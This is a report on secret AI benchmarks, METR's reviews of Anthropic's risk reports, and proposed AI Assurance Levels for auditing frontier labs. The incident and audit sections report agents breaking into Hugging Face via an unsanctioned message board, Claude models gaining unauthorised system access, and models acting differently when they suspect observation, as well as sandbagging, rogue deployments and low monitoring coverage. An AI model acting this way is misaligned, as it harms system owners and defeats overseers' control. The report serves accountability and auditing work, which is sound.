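Developers can still train a model on questions similar to the hidden ones. A model can generate new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers with a program and train on the successful attempts, perhaps millions of times. The foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned the benchmark. The model had evidently learned the format in training, but this doesn't show that it had seen the hidden puzzles.

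For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore made the private games different from the public ones. This makes practice on the public games less useful, but it also prevents outsiders from judging the private games by the public ones.

### How the test software changes the score

The same model can get very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns its moves. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected to the official settings. Its own harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long conversations. The foundation now reports results from two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write, while the provider adapter uses the company's own memory features.

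| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (best runs) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the others come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results of 4 December. In March, the best models had scored below 1 per cent.

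The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with 7.8 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's score came from the provider adapter, while Sol's came from the standard harness. Readers could discover the mistake without seeing the hidden games because the foundation labels each result and publishes its testing code.

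The foundation's written policy is a less reliable guide to its practice. The policy limits each run on the semi-private set to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more than $17,000. The foundation also relies on one run per setting, so readers can't see how much the score would vary if it repeated the test.

### What to report when the questions are secret

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, lists what developers should report about chemical and biological tests of AI models, where publishing the full question set could be dangerous, including a sample question, the grading method, the model version and the uncertainty of the score. The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues, which apply to AI tests in general, also cover held-out questions, contamination and data access, and link each score to a particular benchmark, subset and scoring rule.

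For a hidden benchmark, a useful report would include at least the following:

| Detail | Example |
|---|---|
| Sample questions, and how typical they are | Epoch publishes 12 of 338 problems |
| Grading rules | One point for each correct answer, which a program checks |
| Version and size of the question set | 180 problems in November 2024, or 290 in February 2025 |
| Model version and harness | The o3 preview or the released o3 |
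| Uncertainty and failed runs | 19 per cent, plus or minus 6, with 3 of 48 attempts failing |
| Who has access, and how others can apply | OpenAI has some of the problems, and others need its permission |

Only the sample reveals any questions. For a weapons test, the developer could replace it with a harmless question of similar form and difficulty.

Failed runs deserve more attention than they usually get. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the model solved one of 48 problems, a score of 2 per cent. But network errors interrupted eight other attempts, which Epoch generally counted as wrong. If the model had solved all eight, it would have scored 19 per cent. Readers can work this out only because Epoch published the number of errors. Epoch also disclosed that xAI, Grok's developer, had paid for the test.

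Most benchmarks come with far less information. Reuel and colleagues checked the public documentation of 635 benchmarks against their own framework and found that the median benchmark's documentation covered only 10.7 per cent of the fields. This is a demanding standard, since they drew the framework from recommendations in 52 papers and don't expect anyone to complete every field. Still, developers could publish much of the missing information, such as the temperature setting and token limit, without weakening a secret test.

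### Alternatives to permanent secrecy

Test-makers could publish old questions on a schedule. Outsiders could then check the answer key and, if the logs were available, regrade past results. The ARC Prize Foundation releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year, and Faisal reports that it plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. But it doesn't promise to publish the hidden games from retired versions. Even a yearly schedule might be too slow, since the best scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from below 1 per cent to 100 per cent in about nine months.

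Replacing questions also costs money, though the human checks are fairly cheap. The foundation paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus a $5 bonus per game completed. Having ten people try each of 135 games would cost about $17,000 before bonuses, roughly the price of Astra's cheapest run. Most of the expense presumably comes from designing the games, including those that fail the human checks.

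Publishing a sample takes less effort and can expose a badly flawed benchmark. If a third of the problems are faulty, a random sample of 12 has less than a 1 per cent chance of containing none of them. If only 5 per cent are faulty, the chance of missing them all is 54 per cent. A clean sample rules out widespread errors but not occasional ones, and only if the test-maker chose it at random and somebody competent checks it.

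An independent body could hold the questions instead, as the foundation does for ARC-AGI and as a government safety institute could for dangerous tests. This keeps the questions away from the companies' staff, but not from their servers, unless the body can run the model elsewhere. For security, Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2, whose weights are public, on another company's servers. The service failed so often that Epoch had to use a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. The independent body also needs funding that doesn't depend on the companies it tests. Hash commitments and secure hardware could make some of its work easier to verify.

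In mathematics, test-makers can avoid having to keep answers secret by asking questions nobody has solved. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began with 14 such problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. Epoch has to retire a problem once somebody publishes a solution, so it charges for access to the programs to help pay for new problems. The method suits only problems whose solutions a computer can check, and some of the problems may have no solution.

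*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 public problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and requires a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Each model gets up to $300 of computing per problem, or $20,400 for the full set. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent. Epoch AI reports that 17 of the problems now have solutions, from any source, and lists when each one appeared. As of 29 October 2026, every model it had tested had a published training cutoff before the first of those solutions appeared. Once newer models can learn the solutions in training, Epoch will have to drop those problems from comparisons or replace them.

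## METR's reviews of unpublished company evidence

A company's case that its models are safe enough to use may depend on evidence that outsiders never see, such as training methods, security measures, staff surveys and records of what the models did inside the company. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems, has seen some of this evidence at several companies. The terms have differed from project to project. To judge METR's conclusions, readers need to know what it saw and who could stop it from publishing.

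METR relies on donations. It isn't short of money, since its *Updates* mention commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. It has taken no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones, though it uses a lot of free access to their models. According to METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, it also accepts no payment for its assessments. A company that dislikes a review therefore can't withhold a fee, but it can refuse to take part next time, and METR can't study unreleased models or internal records without permission.

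*How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes METR's six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Staff should not comment on a company based on non-public information, so what the public learns depends largely on each project's publication terms.

### Anthropic's 2025 pilot report

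In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on its own models and asked METR to criticise it. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The official review began on 20 August, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and METR published it on 28 October. Anthropic gave a small METR team

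- the full report, and the redacted version it planned to publish;
- a full draft of a review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing team;
- sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour;
- the internal evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 was below a company threshold for dangerous autonomy.

METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions its conclusions would depend on. One was that no training had reduced the abilities METR was assessing. Another was that METR's access was good enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers, so readers can't tell which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

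At least one of Anthropic's answers was doubtful. Anthropic first indicated that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out suspicious reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and revised parts of its report. Readers of the public report could not have found this problem, and Anthropic might not have looked for it if METR hadn't asked.

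METR tried to compare the answers with what employees knew. Anthropic asked for volunteers on its internal chat system, and METR could contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak test, because if a fifth of the relevant staff knew of an error, an interview with one person chosen at random would miss it 80 per cent of the time. Five interviews would still miss it about 33 per cent of the time.

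In the end, METR agreed with 14 of the 16 claims it assessed and mostly agreed with the other two. It sorted the issues it raised by severity. A minor issue was very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion, a significant one added real uncertainty without affecting that conclusion, and a critical one would probably affect it. An earlier draft of the review had 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version has 3 significant, 9 minor and no critical issues.

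Anthropic had addressed many of METR's points in the meantime, but some of the final 12 issues are new, so the drop from 23 to 12 doesn't measure how many it fixed. Readers can't see the earlier drafts, so they also can't tell how often Anthropic strengthened its original claim by supplying missing evidence and how often it weakened the claim to fit the evidence it had.

Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication, under a non-disclosure agreement. METR's informal understanding was that the review was meant to catch leaks, not to approve its conclusions. METR reports that Anthropic made no changes.

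### Four tests for a redaction

Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the passages it planned to remove. METR had to consider four things:

| Test | Question | METR's answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What kind of material did the company remove, and how much? | Small amounts, mostly technical details of training and of differences between models, with every gap marked |
| Justification | Does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gives in public? | Yes: the passages could help people misuse models or help competitors |
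| Balance | Is the cut a reasonable compromise between the company's legitimate interests and the public's interest in transparency? | Yes: publishing the passages would have brought little benefit, or done harm |
| Materiality | Does the removed text affect the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | Two kinds of detail mattered to METR's overall assessment |

A redaction can pass some of these tests and still mislead readers. Suppose the company behind Corvid, the invented model that finds security flaws, concludes in a risk report that its staff would notice if Corvid attacked a real network. It removes one sentence, which says that its monitoring software reads 3 per cent of Corvid's actions. The company marks the cut and has a good reason for it, since the figure could help an attacker. But the conclusion looks doubtful if the software misses 97 per cent of what Corvid does. A reviewer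 who tests for materiality could say publicly that the monitoring covers too little to support the conclusion, without revealing the figure.

One of the two material redactions in the 2025 report concerned effective compute, an estimate of how much computing a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. If a company doubles its computing and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, its effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic used such estimates to rule out a dramatic jump in ability from the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4. The other redaction concerned the differences between Opus 4 and Opus 4.1.

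METR thought Anthropic was right to remove both but recommended that it summarise them. In response, Anthropic added to the public report that it had shared this information with METR. Readers can therefore see where information is missing, but not what it was. They have to rely on METR's review, and METR had to rely on Anthropic for the effective compute estimates because it couldn't verify them directly. METR's agreement that the low-risk conclusion also applied to Opus 4.1 depended on redacted information too.

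METR's stated materiality test covers only redactions that affect the reviewer's disagreements. A redacted fact can matter just as much if it is the reason the reviewer agrees. In practice, METR reported any redaction that was material to its assessment of the claims, which is more useful to readers.

### Evidence that a company never put in its report

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. METR corrected the labels on two of the cuts and thought part of one passage could be public. Making these small corrections required reading the cut passages.

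METR reviewed two versions of this report, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026, and published both reviews in March. It recommended the first review because it covers the report as METR originally received it. This improves on the 2025 pilot, in which readers learned how many issues an earlier draft had contained but not what they were. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. Its confidence rested partly on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, namely that the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

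The four tests apply only to text that a company writes and then removes. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development (R&D) in a broader Anthropic document, the February 2026 Risk Report. In automated R&D, AI does more and more of the work of building better AI. METR found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey of how staff used the models provided little information about the overall risk, because of its sample size, Anthropic's framing and the level of detail in the questions.

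This report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But METR points out in an updated review that the report relied substantially on private evidence, including internal tests, signs of faster research and the survey, whose results Anthropic only summarised. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but it didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

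A reader who judged openness by counting redactions would have thought this report more open than the one on Opus 4.6. Companies could prevent this mistake by listing all the important evidence that a report relies on but omits, whether or not an earlier draft contained it.

### How METR wrote the Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published a report of its own on four companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It looked at whether the AI agents that these companies used internally could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how the process worked:

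1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its technology was improving.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. It could have facts removed or ask METR to present them without naming the company.
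4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. It made minor corrections and additions in response to comments, but the companies had no right to approve or block the report.

In this process, METR chose the question and gathered the evidence. In its earlier reviews, it had responded to arguments that Anthropic chose to make, and a reviewer who only responds can overlook a risk that the company never mentions. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust.

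The companies had approval over the facts METR published but not over its conclusions, so METR could state an opinion without being able to publish all the evidence for it. METR therefore used a redaction summary statement at the top of the report to tell readers that the companies had removed no information important to its conclusions, except where the report noted the removal.

### What the companies could still keep out

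METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it approved the first of its non-public facts for the report. Readers therefore don't know whether any company besides the four in the report took part and then withdrew. If two others had left after damaging private reports, readers who took the remaining four as typical of the industry would be too optimistic, even if everything METR wrote about those four were true.

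The right to leave also gave the companies bargaining power. If METR objected too strongly to a redaction, it risked losing the rest of that company's evidence.

METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it describes this judgement as subjective. The companies also removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR didn't note these cuts. Readers therefore can't conclude from the redaction summary statement that the companies removed little. Several small omissions can also matter together, and readers can't check how METR weighed them.

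METR depends on good relations with the companies and is open about how this influenced the report. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason, and set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions. It avoided inviting comparisons between companies, although these might have helped customers or regulators identify the one with the weakest safeguards. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR lists this among the effects of its relationships, so it might have been less cautious about a company whose cooperation it didn't need, though any careful author would leave out a claim that is hard to defend.

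METR stands by its conclusions. All these pressures would have made the report milder, so readers have little reason to discount its warnings. They have more reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the absence of a warning.

METR had good reasons to accept such terms in a first attempt. Participation was voluntary, there was no established template, and the companies couldn't know what METR would find. A way out made agreeing less risky for them. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval, so a public report that companies couldn't veto was a gain. If METR had insisted on stricter terms, it might have had fewer participants or seen less.

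These reasons weaken each time METR repeats the exercise, because companies will know what to expect. METR wants clearer standards for what companies should disclose to assessors and the public, and tentatively planned a similar process for late 2026. It could start by publishing how many companies join and how many leave. Even without names, readers would then know whether the report covered every company that had agreed to take part.

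### Investigations after incidents

METR has also investigated cases in which AI agents did something harmful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR's president discussed the incident before a US Senate subcommittee in September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Investigators can establish such numbers only from detailed records of what the agents did, which the developer normally holds.

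Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own in July, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced plans for an independent review by METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had found the three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts (records of a model's work). In August, before METR had published anything, staff assembling transcripts to share with it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

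Vilhuber suggested that economists are more careful when they know somebody else could check their data, and this episode fits his hypothesis. But it also shows a weakness in the arrangement. Anthropic chose which files to assemble, so if its staff had not noticed the missing transcripts, METR might not have known they existed.

Missing files are a more serious problem when investigating an incident than when reviewing a report. A reviewer can reject a claim that lacks evidence, but an investigator who never receives the relevant transcript may conclude that nothing happened. Investigators therefore must be able to search the company's records themselves, or at least see a complete list of them. METR had published a proposal in July on what access such investigations might require and how investigators should share their findings.

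### Closer access to Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised ongoing, "employee-like" access for outside evaluators such as METR. The evaluators would work inside the company, verify that it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had employee-level access to internal systems by mid-October.

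The terms of METR's work at Anthropic still varied widely that autumn:

| Publication in 2026 | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Claude Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | It could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the result |
| Review of the Risk Report's section on misalignment, 20 October | Only Anthropic's internal version of the report | It could redact any part or veto publication, but did neither |
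| Review of the Risk Report's section on automated R&D, 5 November | The private report and extensive other non-public data | It could redact non-public information |
| Assessment of how AI is accelerating Anthropic's R&D, 5 November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over eleven weeks | It could redact non-public information |

The test of Mythos 5.1 gave Anthropic the most direct influence over the wording. METR (2026) drafted the summary, and Anthropic could edit it before including it in its own description of the model. METR approved the final text, which assures readers that it agreed with every sentence, but they can't see what Anthropic changed.

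The two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report appeared 16 days apart. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the new kind of access, and they expected different terms in future. In response to Anthropic's comments, they made minor changes to the wording and method but did not change their conclusions.

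METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes the later review. This time METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated R&D, a statement that a company with full control over the text would have had an obvious reason to remove.

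Anthropic's Risk Reports come under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists several recent changes to this policy, including to its rules on redactions and on how Risk Reports are reviewed. Anthropic can change these rules again, unlike the legal rules on redaction in the EU and California. If a company can decide when it needs an outside reviewer, its promise to use one is weaker than a legal duty.

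Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, similarly objects to Amodei's comparison with banks, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes and no bank can do that to its regulator. Gyges also considers METR too small and too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and an accountant with such ties to a client might have to step aside. METR has also disclosed that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees.

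The point about authority is the most convincing, because METR's willingness to criticise doesn't help if a company ends its access. Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. METR has twice published unwelcome findings about Anthropic's work on automated R&D, and its questions led Anthropic to correct the 2025 report. Still, these cases can't show how many other findings stayed private.

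### A report with most of the key evidence removed

METR's 5 November assessment is the clearest test so far of whether better access leads to better public evidence. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by as little as 1.3 times or as much as 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI.

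METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's aim of removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Outsiders cannot easily judge this reason, because withholding such information could make everyone safer by slowing a race between AI companies, but it also helps Anthropic's business by keeping useful knowledge from competitors.

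METR handled the redactions more openly than it had in the Frontier Risk Report. It announced them at the top and added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. Readers can see from the table how much is missing, which is more than they learned about the smaller redactions in May, but they still can't check METR's reasoning against the evidence.

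This matters more than usual because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were quite uncertain about how to put it together. An honest reviewer can report what a removed passage implies if it contains one clear number, but when experts could reasonably read the evidence in different ways, readers would benefit from hearing from more than one of them. A second team with the same access could at least show whether the conclusion depends on METR's judgement. AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale for how deeply an auditor has looked, would not settle that question, since a single team can look deeply and still misinterpret what it finds.

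Cotra (2026) had warned about this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra works at METR but was expressing a personal view. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for anyone to verify. Cotra therefore thinks it is too early to talk of "auditing" such claims, and that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement. On this view, redactions weaken the report they appear in and also prevent other researchers from learning how to do the next assessment better.

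Companies have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public AI models, and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. The risk of a leak is a reason to limit who sees the evidence and to protect it well, but not a reason to show it to only one outside organisation.

On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions and asked for the full report on the committee's behalf. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify.

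Byrne (2026) replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December, pointing out that a good reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. White's letter had mainly explained why competitors shouldn't see the material, and a confidential copy would reach them only if somebody leaked it. The committee would probably need technical advisers to understand it, and Anthropic would have to trust them as well.

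## AI Assurance Levels: grading how deeply an auditor has looked

In autumn 2026, METR based one review of Anthropic on a single document and spent eleven weeks inside the company for another. Readers could easily mistake these for the same kind of check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such reviews. The levels describe how much an auditor has examined, and therefore how confident the auditor can be.

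| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can use | What a good result rules out | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, its reasoning, some documents and key staff | Glaring faults, and dangers that standard tests reveal | The company's statements are true |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs and training data, safety records, staff from several departments | Careless safety work and selective reporting, in the parts examined | Those parts are typical, and nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
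| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data, any member of staff, internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Nobody has a way round the checks that their designers don't know about |

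The level measures how deeply the auditor has looked, not how well the company has done. An auditor could conclude at AAL-3, and therefore with great confidence, that a company's safeguards are poor.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of frontier models, which they define as models no more than a year behind the best. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, for instance those whose models were within three months of the best at some point in the past year. They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice, because most outside evaluators in 2025 had no more access than ordinary customers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

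The paper that proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first AAL-1 audits, though METR published it before the scale existed. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic comes closer to AAL-2 in length and access to staff. But it covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and AAL-2 also covers safety practices more broadly.

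### One claim at four levels

Suppose a company announces that its new model is below its threshold for dangerous biological help. The company set the threshold at 100 harmful answers to 500 secret questions, and its graders counted 60.

At AAL-1, auditors get a few weeks to ask the model their own questions, including a version with the safety filters switched off. They could sign a statement that they found no evidence of dangerous biological help in three weeks of testing. They would still be taking the company's word that its graders counted 60 harmful answers and that customers use the same model the auditors tested.

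At AAL-2, auditors can rerun part of the company's test and check its grading. To hide a result that reached the threshold, the graders would have had to mark at least 40 harmful answers as harmless. If the auditors regraded a random sample of 50 of the 440 answers marked harmless, they would have less than a 1 per cent chance of missing all of these errors. They would also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and use statistical signatures to check that the tested model is the one on sale. They could sign a statement that they had reproduced the result and that the company had followed its own rules for releasing this model. They could still miss a more dangerous version that the company never mentioned.

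At AAL-3, the auditors stay for years and can examine every model and the records of how the company used its chips. They could attest that no model from a large training run had reached the threshold, but they would still rely on their monitoring equipment, which a determined company might tamper with.

At AAL-4, several independently chosen teams make surprise inspections, and whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting hidden computing. The chips must also supply signed evidence of what they ran. The auditors could then certify that the company had stayed below the threshold even if it had tried to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues borrowed this standard from arms control and think the United States and China might need it to verify an agreement on AI safety.

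The step from AAL-2 to AAL-3 matters most to a suspicious reader, because auditors then stop assuming that the company is honest. Even with an honest company, however, an accurate test can give a misleading picture of the risk:

- The company may offer drug researchers a version with weaker filters, which the auditors didn't test.
- It may connect the model to a new search tool a week after the audit.
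- The model may refuse dangerous questions but help an agent that splits the same work into harmless-looking steps.
- A thief may copy the weights from a poorly protected server and remove the refusals.

Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, because the auditor treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole. An AAL-1 audit can rule out only some of them. Higher levels rule out more because the auditors look at more systems and keep watching for changes. Under the proposal, an audit's conclusion would also lapse when the model or its safeguards change significantly, but there is no agreement yet on how large a change should count.

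### Four kinds of access

Access is only one part of an assurance level, since auditors with full access may still have too little time to use it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses a separate scale of three access levels, AL1 to AL3, whose name is easy to confuse with AI Assurance Levels. The paper comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project.

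At AL1, evaluators can only ask the model questions and read its answers, as a customer would. They can show that a model sometimes gives dangerous help, but not that it never does, because they can try only a limited number of questions.

Access level AL2 includes the model's raw reasoning and the probabilities it assigns to each token. An AAL-1 audit should include both, so even the lowest assurance level requires more than the lowest access level. However, reasoning has become a less reliable guide to a model's behaviour. In August 2026 the research laboratory Transluce reported that leading models behave differently depending on whom they think they are talking to. The effects were small on average, but answers to AI company staff tended to be more cautious. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that older models sometimes mentioned in their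 reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do.

Access to weights and other internals can mean permission to read them or to change them. Auditors who can read them have another way to look for sandbagging. Those who can retrain the model can try to remove its refusals and find out what someone who stole it could do with it. Hurel and colleagues put limited retraining at AL2 and full access at AL3.

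Company documents become more detailed at each RUSI level, from basic documentation at AL1 to the reasons for design decisions at AL3. The scheme doesn't include access to staff, although interviews across several departments are part of what separates AAL-2 from AAL-1. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people. Chiodo exaggerates when he says a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, but an employee can tell auditors which documents matter and whether anyone follows the written rules.

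### The security risks of deeper access

Companies worry that outside evaluators will leak their secrets or give an attacker a way in. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and made a matrix rating how much each type of access contributes to each of eight security risks. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, not that the attack is likely or the damage would be great.

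| What the evaluator can use | Risks with a high rating |
|---|---|
| Queries and answers | Bypassing the safeguards |
| Internals, read only | Theft of the model; accidental exposure |
| Internals, with permission to change them | Tampering with the model; bypassing the safeguards; use in real attacks; access that continues after the evaluation |
| System settings | None |
| Training data | Rebuilding the model's abilities; accidental exposure |
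| Test data and results | Accidental exposure |
| Connected tools and systems | Access that continues after the evaluation |
| Computing hardware | Stolen passwords or keys; access that continues after the evaluation |

Permission to change the internals has the largest number of high risk ratings. Hurel and colleagues write that queries and test data carry the lowest overall risk, but in their matrix each of these has a high rating, while system settings have none. They describe the ratings as indicative and want to revise them as evidence accumulates.

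The paper lists technical, procedural and contractual controls for most of the risks. To prevent theft, the weights would stay on secure hardware from which evaluators couldn't copy them. The company and the evaluators would log each session, screen staff and agree to destroy leftover data. Accounts would require two-factor authentication and expire automatically. Evaluators who discovered a dangerous ability would have to tell the developer within a fixed number of hours.

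The list omits tampering with the model, the most obvious danger of letting outsiders change it. Letting evaluators retrain only an isolated copy, a control that appears under another heading, would help.

Other controls could weaken the audit. Hurel and colleagues want developers to review patterns in the evaluators' queries, which could reveal an attempt to copy the model. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent developers from watching the tests, because developers could learn to prepare for them. A neutral host could meet both aims by keeping the logs and opening them only if it suspected misuse.

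The leak of Meta's LLaMA is a good argument against handing out model weights, but a much weaker one against letting auditors examine them on site. In 2023 Meta gave the model to approved researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, after which no one could recall them. Meta had let the researchers take copies, which auditors working on a secure server wouldn't need.

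### Minimum terms for an evaluation

An auditor can have deep access and still work under bad terms. AEF-1, a 2025 standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, the standard covers several matters:

- Payment must not depend on the result.
- Evaluators must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company.
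- Evaluators must be free to choose their methods, including what counts as success or failure.
- Readers should learn who did the evaluation, what it covered, and what limits the company placed on access and publication.

A short test using only queries could presumably meet these conditions, while a long audit on secret terms would not, so an audit report should give both its assurance level and its terms. About a dozen people, including Brundage and METR's president, helped write both AEF-1 and the AAL proposal. AEF-1 therefore largely reflects the evaluators' own view of fair terms, and a company can refuse those terms unless a customer or a law requires them.

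Brundage and colleagues also suggest who should see the results. The company's board, senior executives and, in some cases, regulators would get the full report. Other staff and government bodies could get a lightly redacted version. The public would get a summary of the scope, level and conclusions, which the company could write if the auditor confirmed it was fair. An arbitrator or a standards body would settle disputes over redactions, so an auditor wouldn't have to choose between accepting a redaction and losing access. If a company refused to show something without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about it, as financial auditors sometimes do.

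### Finding and paying the auditors

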